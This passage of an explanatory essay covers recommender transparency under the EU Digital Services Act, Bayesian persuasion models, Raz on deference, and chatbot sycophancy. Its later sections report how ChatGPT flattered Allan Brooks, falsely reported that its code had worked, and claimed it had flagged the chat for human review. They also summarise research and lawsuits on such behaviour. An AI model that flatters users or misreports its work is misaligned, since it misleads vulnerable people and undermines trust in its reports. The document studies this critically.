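The second change reflects a shift in who selects the audience. An advertiser can now specify a broad group and let Facebook's software find the people in it who are most likely to respond. In a 2019 study, Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought job advertisements with the same broad targeting and found that Facebook delivered some of them to audiences that differed sharply by sex and race. A complete list of the advertiser's choices would not have explained these differences, because the software produced them. The notices now have to describe the software's prediction as well as the advertiser's instructions,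 and a list of topics used in the prediction gives readers little idea of which ones mattered.

### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires some of these disclosures. It has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to most others since February 2024, with exemptions for small companies. Its requirements for advertisements differ from those for other recommendations.

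For each advertisement, a platform must show who is behind it and who paid for it. It must also give "meaningful information" about the main parameters that determined who sees it and, where possible, about how to change them. This information must be easy to reach from the advertisement. The largest platforms must also keep a public, searchable archive of the advertisements they have shown.

For other recommendations, Article 27 requires only a general explanation in the platform's terms and conditions, which must set out the recommender's main parameters, including which criteria matter most and why. A platform that offers several ways of ranking content must let users switch between them easily. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, the use of personal data to infer a user's interests.

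The Act does not entitle users to a reason for each film, post or product they are recommended. A general account of how a system works can be accurate and still fail to expose a particular deception. Even if OkCupid had published its full formula, a user shown a false 90% match would have had no reason to doubt it. The option without profiling may protect users better, because they can compare the rankings with and without it and see what their personal data changed.

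The European Commission has enforced the Act's rules on advertising archives more firmly than its rules on explanations. In December 2025, it issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against the social network X, partly for defects in X's archive of advertisements. Earlier that year, the Chinese online marketplace AliExpress had made legally binding commitments, including to make its advertising and recommendations more transparent. In February 2026, the Commission began investigating, among other things, whether the fashion retailer Shein properly discloses the main parameters of its recommender.

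National courts can also apply the Act. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled for the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom in a case about the Facebook and Instagram feeds. Meta offered a feed without profiling, but users had trouble finding it, and the apps went back to the profiled feed when users reopened them. The court ordered Meta to make the choice easy to reach and to keep it in place once a user had made it.

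## When obeying a bare recommendation is rational: a worked model

A shopper who knows that a recommender favours its owner's profits may still have good reason to follow it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how this can happen, using the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The same mathematics applies to an online shop.

Suppose 30% of the shop's products are good and 70% are bad, and only the seller can tell which are which. The seller wants to sell every product, but the user buys one only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. Before the user arrives, the seller publicly commits to recommending every good product and recommending each bad one with probability *q*. (In earlier sections, *q* was the share of recommendations that are right.) The user knows this rule but sees only "buy" or "don't buy".

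By Bayes' rule, the probability that a recommended product is good is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*). The user buys only if this is at least 0.5:

- 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*) ≥ 0.5
- 0.3 ≥ 0.15 + 0.35*q*
- *q* ≤ 3/7

At *q* = 3/7, the seller recommends all 30 good products in every 100 and 30 of the 70 bad ones. The user buys all 60. In the table, the user gains one point for each good purchase and loses one for each bad one.

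| Seller recommends | Chance that a recommended product is good | Sales | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 30 good products | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| The good products and 30 bad ones | 50% | 60 | 0 |
| The good products and 40 bad ones | 43% | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 products | 30% | 0 | 0 |

With its best rule, the seller sells twice as much as an honest shop would, but the user does no better than someone who never buys anything. The user follows every recommendation, including those not to buy, and makes the right decision on 70 products out of 100, the same number as if they had ignored the recommendations and bought nothing.

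The user is never deceived. "Don't buy" always means that the product is bad, and "buy" means that it is as likely to be good as bad. These beliefs average out to the user's starting probability that the product is good (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a rational user's beliefs must average out in this way, and that this is the only limit on what the seller can lead the user to believe. If the starting probability is *p* and the user needs a probability of *t* to buy, the seller can sell at most a share *p*/*t* of the products.

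At exactly 50%, the user has no preference between buying and not buying, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the user then does what the seller wants. This assumption matters little, because a seller who recommended 29 bad products instead of 30 would give the user a small reason to buy and lose only one sale.

### The obedience condition

A recommendation is obedient if, given what it reveals, the recipient expects to do at least as well by following it as by doing anything else. *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) gives one such condition for each possible recommendation. In the shop, the condition for "buy" is 0.3 − 0.7*q* ≥ 0, which again gives *q* ≤ 3/7. The condition for "don't buy" always holds, because the seller never says it about a good product.

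Their example is a regulator who wants a depositor to leave money in a bank that is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. Suppose the depositor gains 0.9 by staying if the bank is solvent, loses 1 by staying if it is insolvent, and gets 0 by withdrawing. The depositor will then obey a regulator who always recommends staying when the bank is solvent, and who recommends staying 90% of the time and withdrawing 10% of the time when it is insolvent.

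Independent information makes depositors harder to steer, which protects them even if they never learn the regulator's reasons. If depositors have a source that is right 70% of the time, Bergemann and Morris's formula implies that the share of insolvent banks from which they withdraw rises from 10% to at least 43%. With a source that is right 82.5% of the time, it rises to at least 67%. These minimums hold even if the regulator knows what the source told the depositor and can tailor the recommendation to it.

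### Replacing every message with a bare recommendation

A shop can say much more than "buy". Suppose that it sorts the same 100 products under three messages, and that the user knows how many products under each are good:

| Message | Products | Good ones | User's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lasts for years" | 10 | 9 | Buys |
| "Good value" | 20 | 12 | Buys |
| "New this week" | 70 | 9 | Doesn't buy |

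If the shop replaces the first two messages with "buy" and the last with "don't buy", the user will make the same purchases. The 30 products marked "buy" include 21 good ones, so each has a 70% chance of being good. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) describes this step as bundling. If buying is the best response to each of two messages, it is still the best response when the user doesn't know which one the shop would have sent.

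Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this works for any set of messages, so in their model a bare recommendation can produce any behavior that a stated reason can. The result doesn't extend to what people believe. The user who reads "lasts for years" is 90% sure of the product, while the user who reads "buy" is 70% sure. That difference would matter for a further decision, such as whether to pay extra for a guarantee.

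Reasons also let users apply their own standards, even when the shop doesn't know them. Someone who needs to be 80% sure would buy the ten products that last for years if the shop gave reasons, but none of the 30 if they were only marked "buy". To produce the same purchases without giving reasons, the shop would have to know each user's standard and tailor its recommendations to it.

The user in the model also treats a message purely as evidence, so neither a placebic explanation nor persuasive wording that revealed nothing about the product would have any effect. If either changes what people buy, they are not responding to messages as the model assumes.

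### Unknown rules, broken rules and reasons that users can check

Users can work out what a recommendation is worth only if they know the rule behind it. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), which studies advice to people whom an algorithm will assess, therefore assumes that the adviser announces its policy. Without this, a user might believe that *q* is 3/7 when the shop recommends everything. That user would buy all 100 products, 70 of them bad, and lose 40 points. OkCupid's users were in a similar position when they believed that a false match score had been calculated in the usual way.

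The seller also has a reason to break an announced rule whenever it sees that a product is bad, because recommending the product anyway might bring another sale. If nothing prevents this, the seller will recommend everything, and a user who expects this will buy nothing. The seller therefore benefits from being unable to break the rule, which raises sales from zero to 60.

Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is realistic where the law requires disclosure, where researchers must register a trial before starting it, or where an organisation has a reputation to protect. A shop that can change its ranking software overnight without telling anyone does not fit these cases well. They also prove that a seller who cannot commit does no better than one who can, so 60 sales is a ceiling. But the ceiling applies only if users correctly anticipate how the seller behaves, which is why the shop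 that misled its user about *q* could exceed it and make 100 sales.

Reasons that users can check may change the result. Suppose the seller already knows which products are good and can prove it with a test that anyone can repeat. A sceptical user assumes that a product without proof is bad. The seller then does best by proving the quality of every good product, which brings 30 sales and gives the user the full 30 points. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* describes an equilibrium of this kind, in which the sender reveals everything. The equilibrium depends on people checking the proof, and the maze experiments suggest that they check mainly when it takes little effort.

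However, Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the original outcome returns if the seller publicly chooses a test before knowing the results, even if the seller may hide results afterwards. The seller picks a lenient test that all good products and three in seven bad ones pass. Every certificate is genuine, but a user who insists on seeing one still gains nothing. A stated reason can therefore be true, faithful and easy to check, but too weak to improve the user's decisions.

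### Asking some users to try the unknown

The seller withholds information for profit. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) shows that an adviser may also need to withhold it for the benefit of users as a group. A navigation app, for example, gets data on how good a road is only if somebody drives on it, but each driver would rather take a road already known to be good.

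In their example, people arrive one at a time and choose between options A and B. The value of A is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 5, and the value of B anything from −5 to 5. Each option has the same value for everyone who tries it. The first person chooses A because it is worth 2 on average, while B is worth 0.

If the adviser announces A's actual value, the second person will try B only if that value is below 0, which happens one time in six. Otherwise, everyone keeps choosing A, even if B is far better.

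Now suppose the adviser keeps A's value secret and recommends B to the second person whenever A is worth 1 or less. On hearing "B", this person can infer that A is worth between −1 and 1, or 0 on average. B is also worth 0 on average, so obeying the recommendation is only just rational, and the chance that the second person tries B doubles to one in three.

If the adviser recommends B to the third person, either the second person tried B and found it better, or A is worth somewhat more than 1 and nobody has tried B yet. The chance that B has already proved better makes up for the risk of being the first to try it. The obedience condition holds for values of A up to about 2.5. (The article gives 3.23, which doesn't fit its own condition.) After a few more people, someone will have tried B, whatever A is worth, and the adviser can recommend the better option to everyone else.

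These ranges imply that later users get 2.6 on average under the secretive policy and 2.25 when the adviser announces everything. Part of this gain comes from making the second person worse off, with an average of 2.0 instead of 2.08. Kremer and colleagues prove that only a limited number of people need to explore, however many follow, so the average loss per person compared with the ideal shrinks towards zero as the number of users grows. If people don't know their place in the queue, the conflict disappears, since each is as likely as anyone else to benefit.

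Kremer and colleagues report that a co-founder of the navigation app Waze admitted that the app sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about that route. A driver told this reason might well refuse, but a driver who sees only an arrow can't tell whether the route is an experiment to help other drivers or a detour that benefits the company. The case for secrecy depends on Kremer and colleagues' assumption that the adviser wants what is best for users on average.

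### Students guessing the colour of a ball

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego, 2019) tested the persuasion model on 384 students at New York University. An urn held one red and two blue balls. One student, the sender, set a rule for which message to send for each colour. A computer then drew a ball. Another student, the receiver, saw the rule and the message and guessed the ball's colour. Receivers earned $2 for a right guess, and senders earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red.

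In theory, a sender who must keep to the rule should report every red ball and half the blue balls as red. A report of "red" is then right half the time, and receivers should always believe it.

In some groups, the announced rule always applied. In others, senders could secretly change it after seeing the ball, and the announced rule produced the message only 80% or 20% of the time. When the rule always applied, receivers guessed red more often the more strongly the message pointed to red, but when it applied only 20% of the time, they largely disregarded the message.

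Receivers obeyed less precisely than the theory predicts. Most guessed red once its probability passed a threshold, but the threshold varied from person to person, so a sender who followed the theory exactly would fail to persuade the more cautious receivers. Given how receivers behaved, senders would have earned the most by reporting roughly 37% of blue balls as red instead of 50%, according to a calculation from the study's figures. A seller who understood this caution would have to give better advice than the simple model predicts.

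Many senders did not find the best rule. Lizzeri and colleagues measured how informative the messages were by correlating the ball's colour with the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make. This correlation is 0 for useless messages and 1 for fully informative ones. With full commitment, the theory predicts 0.50 whether or not senders can lie, but the measured correlation was 0.34 when they could lie and 0.77 when they could only report the true colour or send an empty message.

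Some senders seem to have ignored that their rule would bind them. When they could lie, they reported every ball as red, so receivers learned nothing from the reports. Those who couldn't lie reported red balls and sent the empty message for blue ones, which let receivers infer the colour. About three in ten of the senders' strategies in the groups with 80% commitment fitted this description. A ban on false statements helped receivers more than the theory predicts, partly because senders were poor at exploiting the alternatives.

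Lizzeri and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Nguyen in which senders chose from a short menu of ready-made rules. A large share of senders picked the best rule given how receivers behaved, so the difficulty of designing a rule may explain some of the mistakes.

These receivers had the sender's announced rule on the screen, were paid for accuracy and learned the result after every round. The experiment shows that people can discount a biased adviser under those conditions, but shoppers rarely have any of these advantages.

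### Raz on replacing one's own judgement

Obeying the seller is rational only in the weak sense that it does no harm on average. The philosopher Joseph Raz set a higher standard for deference. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out the main parts of the answer:

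- **Normal justification:** people would act more in line with the reasons that already apply to them if they followed the authority than if they tried to follow those reasons directly.
- **Independence:** on the matter in question, acting well is more important than deciding for oneself.
- **Pre-emption:** the directive replaces the reasons that the authority was supposed to weigh. People shouldn't put it on the scales next to those reasons as one more consideration.

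Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. Raz calls such rules opaque because they tell people what to do without showing what is good about doing it. If the board is better than the members at judging how to run a marina, a member has reason to comply without being told why. A member who weighs the fun of a water slide against the ban would be counting that fun twice, since the board should already have considered it.

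Raz's argument for pre-emption concerns authorities that impose duties, which a recommendation doesn't do, but it also applies to a reliable black-box adviser. Suppose the adviser is right on 90 of 100 yes/no questions, a person working alone is right on 70, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the adviser will be right on 27 of those. A person who always follows the adviser gets 90 right, while one who overrides it in half of the disagreements, with no skill in choosing which, gets 80.

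By Raz's standard, the seller in the shop has no claim to deference, because the user decides equally well without the recommendations. A dating site might meet the normal justification condition but fail the independence condition if people care more about choosing a partner themselves than about choosing the most compatible one.

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that better results are the wrong kind of reason for authority. A budgeting app may manage someone's money better than they do, so following it is sensible, but that doesn't give the company behind the app a right to demand obedience or to complain if the user spends the money on a holiday. If Darwall is right, an institution can't justify a demand merely by showing that its software is usually accurate.

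### Knowing when the adviser is out of its depth

Raz's account also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, and Placani doubts that they can. Placani argues that meeting the condition of normal justification may give people grounds only for acting as if the authority were legitimate, without showing that it is, and that the idea of following reason better may be too vague. People may also have no common measure for comparing better decisions with the value of deciding for themselves.

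A more practical difficulty with an opaque adviser is that a good overall record can hide poor performance on some kinds of case. Suppose that 80 of 100 cases are ordinary and 20 are unusual. The adviser is right on 76 of the ordinary cases and 10 of the unusual ones, while a person working alone is right 70% of the time on both kinds.

| Policy | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always decide alone | 70 |
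| Always follow the adviser | 86 |
| Follow it on ordinary cases, decide alone on unusual ones | 90 |

Raz's theory can accommodate this, since an authority may be legitimate on some matters and not on others. The adviser then deserves deference only on ordinary cases. But a person who can't recognise an unusual case won't know when to stop deferring, and a bare recommendation looks the same in both kinds of case. Treating too many cases as unusual also reduces accuracy, because a person who decides alone on 16 ordinary cases as well as the unusual ones loses the four extra right answers again.

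One reply is that people need reasons to trust the adviser on a type of case, rather than the adviser's reasons for a particular recommendation. Separate accuracy figures for ordinary and unusual cases would be enough if people could tell which kind they had. Similarly, a patient can choose a surgeon by the results of past operations without understanding the surgery.

This reply works less well when no category captures the cause of the adviser's failure, as with the street festival in the earlier handbag example. If the algorithm's figure already allows for the festival, an employee who adds more stock counts it twice. If it doesn't, the festival is not among the reasons that the recommendation replaced, so Raz's argument for pre-emption doesn't cover it. To tell which is the case, the employee needs only an accurate list of what went into the calculation.

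## Chatbots that confirmed a false picture of the world

People who doubt a chatbot's answer often ask it whether it is sure. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter on the outskirts of Toronto, did this more than 50 times in May 2025, after ChatGPT told him he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. It reassured him each time. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times reconstructed what happened from a transcript of more than 3,000 pages. Their investigation appears in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

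### Three weeks in May

Brooks began by asking ChatGPT about pi, which had come up in a video his eight-year-old son wanted him to watch. Brooks, who had not finished high school, then remarked that physicists seemed to be taking a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful" and soon called his vague idea about numbers and time "revolutionary". At midnight, eight hours after the first question, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

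Brooks still wanted proof. ChatGPT wrote some real programs that tried to use the theory to break the encryption that protects payments. The programs made little progress, but ChatGPT reported success, and Brooks lacked the expertise to notice. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom the reporters consulted, was not convinced by the formulas or the programs and said that they mixed the technical meanings of terms with looser ones.

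The supposed success made the discovery look dangerous, because anyone who could break that encryption could endanger the world's payments. ChatGPT told Brooks to warn people, drafted the messages, and suggested that he call himself an "independent security researcher" on LinkedIn. Brooks wrote to security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency, and called the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Only a mathematician at a US federal agency replied, asking for proof.

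ChatGPT said the others were silent because the findings were so serious. When Brooks wondered whether he had attracted unwelcome attention, it answered that at least one national security agency was probably watching him. He told a friend not to mention it to anyone.

Near the end of the month, Brooks asked whether the whole thing could be a hallucination, and ChatGPT replied, "The work is sound." He then described the theory to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which said the chance that it was true was close to zero. When Brooks took this answer back to ChatGPT, it conceded after a long exchange that none of the theory was real. He had spent about 300 hours on the conversation in 21 days.

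### Why fifty checks did not help

Suppose Brooks had started by giving his theory one chance in a million, and had treated each reassurance as an independent test that is right 60% of the time. Each reassurance would then multiply the odds that his theory was true by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Fifty of them would multiply the odds by about 640 million and leave him more than 99% sure.

This calculation is wrong because the answers are not independent tests of the theory. If a chatbot would reassure its user whether the theory was true or false, each reassurance multiplies the odds by 1, so fifty of them leave the odds unchanged. Brooks couldn't tell whether ChatGPT would do this. The only outside evidence he was getting was that experts didn't answer his emails. ChatGPT gave him a reason to discount it, since experts might not reply either because they thought he was a crank or because his discovery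 alarmed them.

Hill and Freedman tested whether Gemini is more truthful than ChatGPT. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the conversation and had each model write the next reply. Both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. Gemini had helped him because it received the whole story in a single message, without three weeks of agreement before it. Opening a new chat might therefore work as well as switching to another company's chatbot, except that ChatGPT can now carry information over from earlier chats. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, said that a new chat is no longer really fresh.

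Users can also get an outside view by accident. Michigan Public (2026) describes another user, James, who was still convinced that he had to rescue his chatbot when he came across the article about Brooks. A few paragraphs in, he recognised his own experience in it.

After the theory had collapsed, ChatGPT gave Brooks another false belief by repeatedly telling him that it had flagged the conversation for review by people at OpenAI. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, found these messages when he studied the full transcript. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew of no such ability, but the messages were so emphatic that he asked the company whether it had added one, and it had not. Brooks contacted OpenAI's support staff himself, but by Adler's account most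 of their replies were generic or irrelevant, such as advice on personalisation settings.

### Transcript and complaint

The transcript can't show how much of Brooks's belief came from ChatGPT. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford who read hundreds of pages of it, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was a factor. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without trouble. His therapist, who unlike Vasan had met him, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

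Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the complaint claims that ChatGPT had served him as a "resource tool" for more than two years before it changed without warning and manipulated him into delusions, devastating his finances and reputation. His lawyers' summary, Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, also alleges that OpenAI rushed the model GPT-4o to market without meaningful safety testing. OpenAI said the situations in this and other suits filed at the time were heartbreaking and that it was reviewing the filings. It told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

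A California court has coordinated the case with others against OpenAI, twelve in all by February 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists whether a chatbot is a product among the open questions. Product liability law applies to products, not services, and OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service".

### A week of conversations with Claude

Brooks's case became famous because it was extreme, so it is weak evidence of how often such cases occur. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched for similar and milder cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

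The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort this person's beliefs by describing the forest as scrubland, their values by pressing them to put economic needs first, or their actions by drafting a public comment that misstates their position.

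A transcript rarely reveals what someone values or what they did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to such distortions. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read only summaries. A summary of the study by Anthropic gives approximately these rates:

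| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

For beliefs, "severe" means that Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. For values and actions, it means the user systematically handed over moral judgments, or many decisions in different parts of life. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of software conversations.

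Where beliefs were at stake, the most common mechanism was the one in Brooks's transcript. Users proposed a theory and asked Claude to confirm it, Claude did so emphatically ("CONFIRMED"), and they built on the answer. Claude rarely invented claims outright. In conversations about actions, users typically asked Claude to write complete messages to partners or relatives and accepted them with few or no changes.

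### What a transcript cannot show

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential distortion had actually occurred. They found evidence that people had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and taken distorted actions in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). They found no evidence of distorted value judgments. The researchers think these figures are probably lower bounds, since people who regret sending a message seldom return to the chat to say so.

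Errors in the other direction are also possible. If a user describes a partner's behaviour and Claude calls it manipulative, the rating model, like Claude, has only the user's side and cannot determine whether that verdict is false. Some people who sent a message Claude drafted would have sent a worse one without help. Because the study had no comparison group, it can't separate what Claude caused from what its users would have believed or done anyway.

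The ratings are fairly coarse. More than 95% fell within one level of a human rater's judgment, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The order of magnitude in the table is therefore more reliable than the exact numbers, which Sharma and colleagues warn against treating as precise.

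The researchers examined a separate sample of over 500,000 exchanges that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down to find out how they felt about such conversations. Exchanges with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, values or actions, got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values or made judgments that were not their own, but stayed above average when there were signs that they had taken on false beliefs.

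Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They often classified an action as distorted because the user expressed regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs up. But the result on beliefs can be explained without this effect. Someone who still believes a false story has no reason to give it a low rating, and most users who had adopted one showed no regret. Approval is a poor measure of accuracy for the same reason that satisfaction was a poor measure of the pension explanations.

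### How approval can teach a model to agree

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Training on human approval can produce it. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the chatbot so that the preference model scores its answers highly. This process can turn a slight preference among raters into consistent behavior. If people prefer the flattering answer in 55 of 100 otherwise equal comparisons, a chatbot trained only to win as many comparisons as possible should flatter every time.

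OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, the month before Brooks asked about pi. It withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the chatbot had become far too flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals holding sycophancy in check.

Selecting replies for approval does not always favour disempowering ones. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test conversations designed to tempt a chatbot into a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced up to 32 replies to each, and a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the one it scored highest. The share of disempowering picks hardly changed when the preference model had more replies to choose from. Such a model seems neither to favour disempowering replies, as raw user ratings tend to, nor to discourage them.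 However, the test conversations were artificial, and the model that graded the replies was inconsistent.

Estimates of how common sycophancy is depend on what researchers count. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues challenged chatbots' answers to mathematical and medical questions, and the models gave way in 58% of cases. But in about 44% of cases the model changed a wrong answer to a right one, as a good adviser should when the user is right. It changed a right answer to a wrong one in only about 15%.

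In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied personal advice, where there is no answer key. They report that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured willingness to make amends, so they don't show whether anyone failed to apologise.

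Newer models are less sycophantic on their makers' tests. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on questions designed to provoke them. Anthropic also reports a decline from one generation of Claude to the next, but says that reducing sycophancy will not be enough, because many users ask the chatbot to decide for them, which it can do without flattering anyone.

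### From changed opinions to changed behaviour

In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, researchers give a model a position to argue for and measure how far people's opinions move, whereas nobody set out to persuade Brooks of anything. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, covers nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

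Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructing it to use a better strategy increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual and using a larger model made less difference. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate. Roughly two-fifths of the original shift remained when the researchers contacted some participants again a month later.

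In the same week, Lin and colleagues published election experiments in *Nature*. In the American experiment, held before the 2024 presidential vote, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Shifts in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. The researchers measured what people said rather than how they voted, and a 4-point shift may not change any votes, since someone who moves from 10 to 14 still prefers the same candidate.

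Hackenburg and colleagues studied this gap in 2026, in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They had models encourage people to sign real petitions or give money to charity, and signatures rose by 19.7 percentage points. AI can therefore change behaviour, at least when the act is quick and the request is immediate. Yet the researchers found no correlation between a conversation's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour. Supplying more information had worked best for changing attitudes, but it had no detectable advantage for changing actions. The size of a shift in opinion is therefore weak evidence of whether people will act differently.

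Personal advice gives a clearer case of people doing what a chatbot recommends. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau and colleagues had British adults discuss their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About three-quarters of them later reported following its advice. Participants felt better at first, but two to three weeks later they were no better off than a control group. Sharma and colleagues cite this trial and another by Kirk and colleagues, and neither found that sustained use had a lasting benefit for well-being. The benefits therefore do not explain why so many people followed the advice, though the compliance rate is based on participants' own reports, and some of the advice may have matched what they were already planning.

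### Rules for models and evidence on compliance

Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document that the company uses in training Claude, sets rules for how the model may influence people. It permits influence through evidence, sound argument, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reason. It also forbids creating false impressions through true statements or selective emphasis, which would cover the misleading truths in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments. It treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. It allows people to rely on Claude if they would endorse this reliance on reflection.

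OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version prohibits a model from steering users to serve its own agenda, including by hiding relevant facts. It also tells models not to flatter people, agree with them all the time, or encourage isolation or emotional dependence on the chatbot. If a user shows signs of delusion or mania, it says the model should acknowledge the person's feelings without reinforcing unfounded beliefs.

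The rule about agendas would not have helped Brooks, because ChatGPT was following his lead rather than pursuing its own plan. The rule against sycophancy would have helped him if the model had followed it. OpenAI had included that rule in the Model Spec in February 2025, three months before his conversation.

In October 2025, OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5's compliance with the guidance on mental health, using more than 1,000 difficult conversations. It reported that 92% of the replies met its standards, compared with 27% for the version it had released in August. The August version had done well on sycophancy, so passing a test of flattery evidently doesn't ensure that a model responds well to distress. OpenAI both wrote the standards and ran the test.

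In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), Sturgeon and other outside researchers tested whether chatbots correct misinformation, leave important decisions to the user and avoid manipulating the user's values, among other things. The chatbots' support for users' agency was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on avoiding value manipulation.

The 1.5 million conversations with Claude come closest to evidence from ordinary use. They took place a month before Anthropic published the constitution, so they don't test it, but they show that a model can behave well in almost all conversations and still confirm delusions or fabricate information in one of every 1,300. Instructions can also conflict with a model's rules. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, promoted conspiracy theories because Costello and colleagues told it to.

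### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had done so in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims, especially to parents, that a harmful product was safe. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent.

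Sycophancy alone is weak evidence of that intention, because training on approval can produce it even if nobody wants it. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research at OpenAI, told Hill and Freedman that the company wants people to return to ChatGPT regularly but not to use it for hours on end. The states' case on this point would be stronger if they could show that OpenAI knew of the problem and did not fix it. Adler found that OpenAI had software that could detect ChatGPT's excessive validation of Brooks but had not connected the software to any response.

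Idaho also claims in its complaint that OpenAI's assurances of safety caused people to "trust and rely on" ChatGPT more, according to passages quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. The West Point experiment partly supports this, since describing the adviser as tested swayed the cadets but not the public.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that he also said the company would keep working with experts on safeguards and with states on industry-wide policies. Much of the complaint, however, concerns past conduct. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, an Associated Press story, notes that all the allegations may predate a version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced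 in August. The states answer that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous.

Oregon has since filed its own suit, which describes ChatGPT's replies as "overly affirming". Engadget's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* reports that the state is seeking at least $2 billion and an order requiring OpenAI to disclose the harms its products pose to children. When Brooks used ChatGPT, every conversation already carried a disclosure at the bottom that it can make mistakes, but its replies insisted that his discovery was real.

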